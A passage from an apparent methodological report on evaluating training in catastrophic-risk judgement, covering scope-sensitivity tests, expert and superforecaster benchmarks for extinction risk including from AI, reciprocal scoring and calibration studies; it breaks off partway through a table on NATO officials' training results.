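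When the research blog Data Colada repeated the experiment, the technique again raised donations, but by less (0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations in two replications, against 0.88 originally). The replications also cast doubt on the explanation. In the original, people gave about $15 when asked to help one child and $18 when asked to help 20. In both replications, people gave significantly more for 20 children than for one, so they were already sensitive to the number of children.

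Larger donations for a group of fixed size don't prove that donors respond to its size. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (Maier, Caviola and colleagues, 2023) varied the group's size to test whether they do. It tested unit asking, which asks about one person before asking about the whole group, and a longer version that raises the number of people step by step until it reaches the full group. Four studies with 2,045 people found no evidence that larger groups attracted larger donations. Asking about one person first gave donations a single boost, whatever the size of the group. A fifth study with 537 people asked for willingness to pay instead of donations, and there people did respond to scope, whichever way the researchers asked. According to *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (2023), research cannot yet identify when the technique works.

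An evaluator who tested two group sizes could see that donations rose equally for both after such an exercise. Without that comparison, the evaluator would see only that concern went up, and might conclude that people had begun to take the numbers seriously.

### How much sensitivity is enough

According to economic theory, people should value small reductions in their own risk of death almost in proportion to the size of the reduction. EPA analysts used a central value of $5.8 million per death prevented, at which a 1-in-10,000 reduction is worth $580. After buying one such reduction, a person is $580 poorer and has almost the same chance of dying as before, so a second should be worth nearly as much. A 2-in-10,000 reduction should therefore be worth nearly $1,160, which means a slope just below 1. The air-bag slopes of 0.30 and 0.14 are far lower.

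For public goods such as wildlife protection, theory allows a much wider range of slopes. Dugstad and colleagues explain that under standard assumptions about preferences, the slope can take any value between 0 and 1, however close to 0. Burrows and colleagues treated slopes under 0.2 as implausibly low, but Dugstad and colleagues object that this threshold has no clear basis in theory or evidence. Their own estimates for renewable energy in Norway range from 0.13 to 0.58. An expert panel that advised the US government after the Exxon Valdez spill wanted responses to be plausibly sensitive to scope, and acknowledged that plausibility is a matter of judgment.

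A low slope implies that each additional unit of harm matters much less than earlier ones. In the bird study, the mean payment was $80 for the first 2,000 birds and only $8 more for the next 198,000, so each additional bird was worth about a thousandth as much as each of the first 2,000. Such preferences are not provably irrational, but it's hard to think of a reason for them when the birds are all alike. An evaluator can do the same calculation for a participant's answers about catastrophes and ask the participant whether they accept the implication.

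Donations are harder to interpret. Someone who has set aside $100 for charity this month may reasonably give all of it whether it would help a village of 500 people or a city of 500,000. If a dose of medicine costs $10 in both places, the gift buys ten doses in either one. Maier and colleagues' results may therefore partly reflect people's budgets, or their thinking about what their own gift would achieve. Asking how a government should divide a large fixed sum between two programmes avoids some of these problems.

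There is also no standard for how steeply worry should rise with risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much worry as a 2, so a slope calculated from ratings depends on how the researcher numbered the scale. An evaluator can still check that worry rises with exposure, as Weinstein and Sandman's dose-response criterion requires. It is uncertain whether compassion, a related feeling, rises with the number of people in need. In an experiment with almost 1,200 people, *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* found more compassion for several children than for one, though the number of children accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no effect of the number of victims on feelings or willingness to help in either of two studies.

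### Why extinction has no agreed slope

People can disagree about how much more concern extinction deserves than a smaller catastrophe without either side having made a mistake. Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk* that the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because extinction would also destroy humanity's whole future.

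The second war kills about 1% more people than the first. Someone who counts only deaths should consider it 1.01 times as bad, a slope of 1. Someone who agrees with Parfit might call it ten times as bad, and their slope between the two wars would be about 229. Each answer follows from an ethical view, and no evidence about nuclear war could show which view is right.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction on 2,507 people from the British and American public and from British universities. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them did when explicitly asked to consider the long-term consequences. A training session about future generations could therefore change people's answers by changing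 what they think about, without improving their judgment of how likely extinction is.

For this reason, a scope test that varies the number of deaths should stay well below extinction and use only catastrophes humanity could recover from. To include extinction, the evaluator can keep the outcome fixed and vary its probability. If someone thinks extinction would be a loss of L, reducing its chance by 1 in 10,000 is worth L/10,000 in expected loss, and reducing it by 2 in 10,000 is worth twice that. The slope should be 1 both for Parfit and for someone who counts only deaths, because L cancels out of the ratio between the two amounts. This test assumes that people should value small reductions in probability by expected loss, which someone who gives priority to near-certain rescues would reject. It also fails for personal payments if L is so large that people would give everything they can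 afford for either reduction.

### The adding-up test

An evaluator can also look for contradictions without deciding how fast concern should grow with the size of the risk. In the adding-up test, the evaluator checks whether people would pay the same for a whole package as they would pay in total for its parts, when they buy the parts one after another.

Suppose a government offers two programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 expected deaths. Someone would pay $60 for the first and, after buying it, another $30 for the second. They should be willing to pay $90 for both, because they would end up with the same protection and the same amount of money either way. If they are, they pass, even though their slope from one programme to both is only about 0.58. Another person might offer $60 for the first programme, $50 for the second after buying the first, and $65 for both. That person fails,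 because the separate payments add up to $110.

The parts have to be valued in sequence because a second programme may be worth less to someone who already has the first. If the person who passed the test had considered the second programme alone, they might have offered $60 for it. The separate prices would then total $120, against $90 for the package, without contradiction. It's also better to ask a different group each question, so that people can't get the right total just by adding up their earlier answers.

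Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, applied the test to a package of improvements in water quality, and people's answers failed it. Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, reanalysed the same data using three other methods of estimating the average payment. With two of them, the difference between the payment for the whole package and the sum of the payments for its parts was not statistically significant. Desvousges and colleagues replied in 2020 that this reanalysis contained a dozen mistakes. Whitehead (2024) accepted one of them, said that correcting it did not change the conclusions, and defended the rest as mostly standard practice.

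The dispute is a reason to be careful with noisy data. The test compares a total with the sum of several averages, each with its own error, so a failure to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small. The test also would not detect a uniform rise in payments, just as the coherence checks do not detect a uniform rise in probabilities.

### Raising the slope with arithmetic

Suppose a trainer teaches participants that if one programme saves a hundred times as many lives as another, they should pay a hundred times as much. A participant who used to offer $10 for the smaller programme and $16 for the larger now offers $10 and $1,000, so their slope rises from 0.1 to 1. They may have learned nothing about the hazard, and their estimate of its probability may not have changed. The $10 may also be arbitrary. If they had offered $1 or $200 for the smaller programme, the same rule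 would still have given them a slope of 1.

A lesson in reading fractions could have a similar effect. Krupnick and colleagues say that surveys can largely avoid people's trouble with fractions by giving every risk the same denominator, such as 10 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the lesson taught people to make that conversion themselves, the slope for small probabilities might rise a lot. The lesson would be useful, especially for the third of people who had been reading the numbers the wrong way round, but the steeper slope wouldn't show that people had become better at judging how likely a pandemic is.

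In an external test, each person sees only one size of risk, so it is harder to pass by multiplying an earlier answer. The evaluator can also use a problem where multiplying gives the wrong answer. If a catastrophe has a constant 3% chance each year, its chance over a century is 95%, but someone who has learned only to multiply will say 300%, or stop at 100%. The evaluator can also describe the same risk as 1 in 10,000 to some people and as 10 in 100,000 to others. Both groups should pay about the same amount. If the training makes people pay more when they see the second description, they have learned to respond to bigger numbers instead of bigger risks.

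## Comparing judgements with experts, forecasters and models

A participant can pass all the tests described so far and still give estimates that are too high or too low by a factor of a hundred. The estimates may agree across formats, be consistent with each other and rise in step with the size of the risk, but none of this shows that their overall level is right. No record of outcomes can show that either, so an evaluator has to use somebody else's estimate in place of the true probability, and the best-known estimates disagree.

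### What experts and superforecasters estimated

The most detailed figures come from the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated the chances of disaster by 2100. It ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI estimates are old by the field's standards. The table shows the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published. The nuclear war figures come from readers of the institute's announcement, who quoted them from the full results.

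| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates was almost the same for both. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is, rather than from anything they know about AI.

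Outside estimates can also differ on which danger is larger. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times their median for engineered pathogens. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 30 times the risk from nuclear war. Ord's figures are for existential risk, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

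Four months of argument did not close the gap between the groups. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions that nobody could check for decades. The format may also have contributed. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and never getting to know teammates who were mostly anonymous. The failure to agree is therefore weak evidence that either side had properly considered the other's arguments and found them unconvincing.

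In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Individuals also differed widely, which the medians don't show. Among the tournament's experts and superforecasters together, excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. The confidence intervals around the medians were much narrower. For total extinction risk, the upper end of the interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about five times for specialists in existential risk. But these intervals measure uncertainty about how the typical member of each group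 would answer, so a large group of people who all made the same mistake would produce a very narrow interval.

### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. Its questions assumed different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

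| Median expert estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. These figures can't replace the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less extreme than extinction. A benchmark also needs a stated scenario. If a participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, that is twice the experts' slow-progress figure if the participant assumes slow progress, but less than half the rapid-progress figure if they assume rapid progress.

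The survey also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public, so superforecasters do not give low probabilities to everything. The agreement between superforecasters and experts on this question is a better benchmark than either group's estimate alone, because the two groups have different backgrounds.

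### How the benchmark decides the verdict

Suppose that after the training session a participant raises their estimate of human extinction by 2100 from 1% to 4%. Compared with the experts' 6%, the estimate has gone from six times too low to 1.5 times too low, but compared with the superforecasters' 1%, it has gone from exactly right to four times too high. The organisers could therefore report either a large improvement or a large new error from the same data.

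Averaging the two benchmarks makes the choice between them less visible, but the evaluator still has to decide how much to trust each group. Because the estimates differ by a ratio, the natural average is the geometric mean, which with equal weights is √(6% × 1%), or about 2.4%. By this standard, the participant's first answer was 2.4 times too low and the second is 1.6 times too high, so they have improved. But if the evaluator gives the superforecasters twice as much weight as the experts, the average falls to 1.8%. The first answer was then 1.8 times too low and the second is 2.2 times too high, so the participant has got worse. Accuracy on short-term questions can provide some evidence about which group to trust more, but how far that accuracy carries over to distant catastrophes is disputed.

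### How researchers produce estimates

It helps to know how researchers arrived at a figure before treating it as a benchmark. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and gives each method informal ratings. The table shows some of these ratings.

| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Hazards studied this way |
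|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Volcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Nuclear war, AI |
| Large scientific models | High | High | Climate, asteroids, pandemics |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Extinction in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, extinction in general |
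| Structured expert discussion | Medium to high | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, extinction in general |

For hazards with a record, researchers can start from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened, but a short record can mislead. Beard and colleagues imagine an asteroid of a certain size with a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that a century of observation would include no impact, and someone who relied on that record alone might conclude that the risk was close to zero. Counting asteroids that narrowly missed would improve the estimate. We also can't find an event that wiped out humanity in our own past, because nobody would be alive to look for it.

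If only small events have occurred, researchers can extrapolate by assuming a pattern in how frequency falls as size rises. Suppose that epidemics killing at least a million people occur once a century, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes them ten times rarer. An epidemic that kills a billion should then occur about once in 100,000 years. If each tenfold increase makes them 20 times rarer instead, it should occur about once in 800,000 years. The data on small epidemics might fit both assumptions about equally well.

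Researchers can estimate the probability of an event with no precedent by breaking it into steps. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a serious false alarm, a 1% chance that nobody recognises the mistake in time if there is one, and a 5% chance that leaders launch if nobody does. An accidental nuclear war would require all three steps, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets 1 in 10,000 a year. If an unauthorised launch could also start a war, with a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, either route is enough, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 1.5 in 10,000.

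The multiplication is correct only if each probability already takes account of the earlier steps. False alarms may be most common during a crisis, when officers are also more likely to believe them, and the 1% would then be too low. Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees, can represent such links, but the analyst must supply even more numbers. Errors also multiply, so two analysts who differ tenfold on each of three steps can differ a thousandfold on the result.

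Two teams estimated the risk that scientists altering influenza viruses to study how they spread would accidentally start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but Beard and colleagues report that their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A researcher comparing two estimates for an extreme solar storm could conclude only that its probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Analysts can also lower their estimates on purpose. When Martin Hellman calculated the risk of nuclear war, he openly chose evidence that would keep the result from looking alarmist.

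Where models are not available, researchers ask experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their estimates over one or more rounds. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct support from models, data or formal arguments.

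Multiplying the medians from an opinion survey can produce a benchmark that misrepresents the experts' views. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will exist by 2100, and the chance that it would then cause extinction. The first answers 90% and 1%, the second 1% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median is 50% for each question, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction from superintelligence. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 0.9%, 0.9% and 25%, with a median of 0.9%. The evaluator should therefore use experts' direct answers to the same question that participants will be asked.

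### When the chance of a flaw exceeds the reported risk

Before using a calculated probability as a benchmark, an evaluator should correct it for the possibility, which Ord and colleagues raised, that the argument behind it is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a new laboratory starting a global pandemic at 1 in 100 million. An evaluator thinks such analyses have a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the theory, model or arithmetic. If this one were flawed, the evaluator would put the risk at 1 in 10,000. The formula gives 0.00000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01, or about 1 in a million. That is about a hundred times the analysis's estimate, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

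An evaluator using the published figure as the benchmark would say that a participant who answered "1 in a million" had exaggerated the risk a hundredfold, even though that answer is almost exactly right by the corrected figure.

The correction matters much less for large probabilities. If the analysis had given 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw would put the overall risk between 9.9% and 10.9%, depending on the risk if the analysis is flawed. A second analysis with different methods also reduces the correction. If each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk of a pandemic falls to about 1 in 50 million.

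Someone also has to estimate P(X if not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed, and the published analysis can't help with that. A mistake in the arithmetic might barely change the answer, or might lower it. People who want to justify alarm can get almost any result by picking a high figure for P(X if not A). The evaluator should therefore choose the figures for this correction before seeing the participants' answers, and explain them.

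### Whether experts should be the standard for the public

Many studies treat experts' estimates as the actual risk and the public's as the perceived risk. Baruch Fischhoff calls this distinction misconceived in *Risk*, an appendix to the 1989 National Research Council report on risk communication. Scientists have to decide which factors to include in an analysis, and they fill gaps in the data with educated guesses. Fischhoff considers those guesses more likely to be overturned than published and replicated results, and more exposed to ordinary psychological weaknesses. Even the most accomplished scientists are laypeople on the parts of a problem outside their training, and a catastrophe usually involves several fields. A virologist may know how a virus spreads but not how governments would respond to it.

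Experts and the public may also be answering different questions. If an expert uses "risk" to mean expected deaths and a member of the public also considers who bears the danger and who profits from it, their ratings can differ even if they agree on the facts. Asking both for the probability of a precisely defined event removes much of this problem.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies that compared experts' risk judgements with the public's and concluded in 2001 that there was little empirical support for the belief that experts' judgements are more accurate. This is a criticism of the evidence and doesn't prove that experts are no better, but an evaluator who assumes they are better is relying on a belief that researchers had mostly not tested.

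Self-selection makes expert opinion on catastrophes harder to interpret. People who think AI might destroy humanity have an obvious reason to study that danger, while those who find the idea silly usually work on something else. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to existential risk. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody tested that explanation, but a group's median can depend on who is willing to take part.

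Averaging the judgements of more experts cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not errors the experts share. Researchers in a small field read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so a hundred of them may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judgements would.

Selection doesn't always raise the estimates. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they tended to deny that this could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and asked what fundamental reason ruled out a disease on that scale. Only one expert still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be sufficient. The experts refused to let Manheim quote them because they feared for their reputations. An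 evaluator who used their first answers as the benchmark would have penalised participants for taking the danger seriously.

The same interviews also support using experts. Once Manheim asked the right questions, the experts could work out what properties such a disease would need, which few members of the public could do. Astronomers have catalogues of asteroids and tested physics, so it would be unreasonable to give the public's guesses about asteroids equal weight. The public's figures are hardly a better standard anyway, since they depend heavily on how a researcher asks the question.

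Experts are a good benchmark where their estimates rest on data or tested models, and a much weaker one where they rest on opinion. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* makes a similar distinction, and suggests that for some hazards it may be appropriate to remain uncertain about orders of magnitude even after a lot of research. For AI, an evaluator can reasonably use expert opinion to check whether a participant's estimate is far outside the range of informed views, but not to decide whether 1% or 4% is the better estimate.

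### Reciprocal scoring

If nobody can check a forecast against the outcome, tournament organisers need another way to reward careful work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. The organisers can calculate that score as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the year 2100.

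The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three answer zero, none of them gains by changing their answer alone, so they can all keep answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models carefully, and that careful modelling leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing the same.

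This reasoning weakens when forecasters expect other people to be mistaken. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, a forecaster loses α times the squared distance from the truth, because they care about being right, and π times the squared distance from the other forecasters' average, because of the prize. Their best answer is:

Forecast = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

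If a forecaster believes that the others are unbiased and has no better guide to the others' answers than their own estimate, they expect those answers to match it and report what they believe. But suppose they think the true risk is 3%, expect the others to say 1%, and care three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best answer is then (3% + 3 × 1%) ÷ 4, or 1.5%, so the prize leads them to report half the risk they believe in.

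Private information creates the same problem. Someone who finds an important article in an obscure language scores better by ignoring it if nobody on the other team will have read it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that others are likely to discover, but not with an original argument that most people would reject. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers, so the organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

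To test the method, the researchers asked people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the answers of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The table shows median errors on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better.

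| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full set of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scoring against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes on the main measure and slightly worse on the other. Both methods clearly beat the control group. But people could find good evidence about all of the quantities they were forecasting, and the answers would be known in less than a month. The experiment therefore can't show that a panel of superforecasters is as good a proxy for the truth about extinction as it is for the truth about next month's oil price.

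In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues also found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. If predicting other people well is a sign of good judgement, these results are evidence for the lower estimates.

If people who predict others' estimates well also give lower estimates of risk, they may know more about the hazard, but the pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median estimate in a group is 1%. Someone who believes 0.8% and guesses that others are similar will predict the median very well, while someone who believes 10% and guesses 5% will do badly, though neither has shown any knowledge of the hazard. In a group with a median of 10%, the same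 habit would make the more worried person the better predictor. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to check whether people who predict others well still give lower estimates in groups where most people are alarmed.

The most basic objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards consensus, which can be wrong. Karger and colleagues accept in their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They recommend trusting reciprocal scores only where these reduce noise or bias, or help predict outcomes that researchers can check.

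Evaluators of a training session need to be even more careful, because participants who were told that the superforecasters' median is 1% can predict it without understanding anything. Evaluators could instead ask them to predict a skilled panel's estimates for hazards that the session didn't cover, and the panel's main reasons. That would show whether participants had learned how informed people think about risk, which is useful to know even if those people are wrong.

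### Scoring against a range

Since no single benchmark deserves full trust, an evaluator can ask which changes would count as improvements under every reasonable one. There is a simple way to find out. If errors are measured as ratios, a move from one estimate to another is an improvement only when the truth is on the new estimate's side of a break-even point:

Break-even point = √(estimate before × estimate after)

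For the participant who moved from 1% to 4%, the break-even point is 2%, which is twice the old estimate and half the new one. Their estimate improved if the true probability is above 2% and got worse if it is below. The evaluator compares this point with a range of outside estimates. The table does so for five participants, using a range from 1% (superforecasters) to 6% (experts).

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Break-even point | Verdict for a true value between 1% and 6% |
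|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.14% | Better throughout |
| 1% | 4% | 2% | Depends on the true value |
| 1% | 20% | 4.5% | Depends on the true value |
| 3% | 30% | 9.5% | Worse throughout |
| 50% | 12% | 24% | Better throughout |

A rise in a participant's estimate is an improvement across the whole range if the break-even point is below the range, and a fall is an improvement across the whole range if the break-even point is above it. The evaluator can then report how many participants improved across the whole range, how many got worse across it, and how many changes can't be judged either way using the benchmarks. A large third group is a legitimate result, and reporting it is more honest than reporting an average distance from a figure that half of the best-informed people reject.

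The 20% row shows why it isn't enough to check whether an answer lies inside the range. The participant moved from 1%, which is inside the range, to 20%, which is well outside it. But if the true value is 6%, the estimate went from six times too low to only 3.3 times too high.

A range between the medians of two groups leaves out half of the estimates in each, so the truth could easily lie outside it. But if the evaluator uses the middle 90% of individual estimates for extinction from AI, which runs from about one in a million to 37%, the verdict on almost every change will depend on the true value. A reasonable compromise is to fix a narrow range and a wide one before the session and report the verdicts for both. Each range should come from recent estimates of the same event, with the same deadline and assumptions about the future.

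The wide range also can't extend by the same factor in both directions, because probabilities stop at 100%. If the best available estimate is 10%, the true probability could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. Astronomers' data allow a much narrower range for asteroid risk, so evaluators should include a question about asteroids even when the training is mainly about AI. If a participant's estimate rises from within that range to a thousand times above it, disagreement between experts and superforecasters can't excuse the error.

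## Testing the same skill on questions that have answers

An evaluator who can't check a participant's estimate of the chance of human extinction can ask instead about something with a known answer, such as how many people die of botulism. If training makes people more accurate on questions like that, it may also have improved their judgement of catastrophes. This is an assumption, and it is much more plausible for some questions than for others. The main options are causes of death with known frequencies, "seed" questions from an expert's own field, events that might precede a catastrophe, and simulated worlds whose designer sets the probabilities.

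### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. The table shows the geometric mean of each group's estimates for five causes.

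| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, after the motor vehicle figure | Estimate, after the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Heart disease killed about 370,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group estimated that it killed only 68 times as many. That is a slope of about 0.33 on the measure used in scope tests, where 1 would be correct.

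The group that heard the larger starting figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, but the two groups' estimates correlated at 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. The test is therefore better at measuring whether people can tell larger dangers from smaller ones than whether their estimates are too high or too low overall.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They warned some students that vivid, memorable or heavily publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them to allow for this when comparing 31 pairs of causes of death. The warning did not help. They then showed students earlier wrong answers to 19 comparisons and asked for better ones. About 54% of the answers from warned students were improvements, compared with 52% from the others.

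The warning may have been about an error that most people don't make. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much coverage to dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people reliably ranked those causes too high only in the original American data. Pachur's other analyses suggest that people rely more on deaths among people they know than on the news. Nobody knows someone who died in a nuclear war between great powers, so people may depend more on the media when they judge catastrophes.

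### Seed questions for experts

Testing a virologist on death statistics reveals little about whether they can judge the risk of a laboratory leak. Roger Cooke's "classical model", a method for combining expert judgements, uses questions much closer to the expert's work. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that experts answer both target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

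Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and three of the true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert would miss at least three about 7% of the time. The chance of at least four misses is about 1%, and of at least five about 0.2%. The full accuracy score is a similar probability that also counts how many values fall above and below the medians. The analyst multiplies it by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and gives experts with higher combined scores more weight on the target questions. Experts below a chosen accuracy threshold get no weight.

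In one study, nine experts estimated the damage that ship-borne invasive species do to the US Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions concerned quantities that agencies had not yet published, such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. The target questions included what the catch would have been if ships had never brought the species in. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and the combined estimate used only two experts' answers. Low scores are common in such studies. Across 33 of them, 233 experts scored below the conventional cut-off of 0.05 and 87 scored above it.

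Seed questions have to be close to the target questions. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their answers don't predict how well they judge quantities in their own field.

Some evidence suggests that performance on seed questions carries over to new ones. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. On a measure that combines accuracy with narrowness, the weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of 33 studies. Its ranges were narrower, which outweighed its lower accuracy score. The test shows only that skill carries over from one seed question to another. Researchers can rarely check answers to the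 target questions, which is why they consult experts.

A long list of seed questions may contain less information than it seems to if the answers are related. If ten questions ask about food prices in ten countries and a war raises them all, an expert who failed to foresee the war gets ten answers wrong because of one surprise. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. The usual test should have rejected 5% of them but rejected up to 68%. Calleo also estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three real studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

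The usual format also doesn't test the much smaller probabilities involved in catastrophic risks. It checks whether values fall outside a 90% range, but not how far outside, so two experts could differ a thousandfold on the chance of an extreme outcome and receive the same accuracy score.

### National security officials and two minutes of training

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind on people who deal with serious threats. In it, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements while studying at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

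The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 58% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence more than cancelled out its benefit. The pattern was similar when they used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers, and even stronger when they made forecasts.

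Friedman also tested a training exercise that took about two minutes. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the earlier results, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

| Average result | Without training | With training |
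|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.291 | 0.274 |
| Distance of answers from 50% | 28 points | 23 points |

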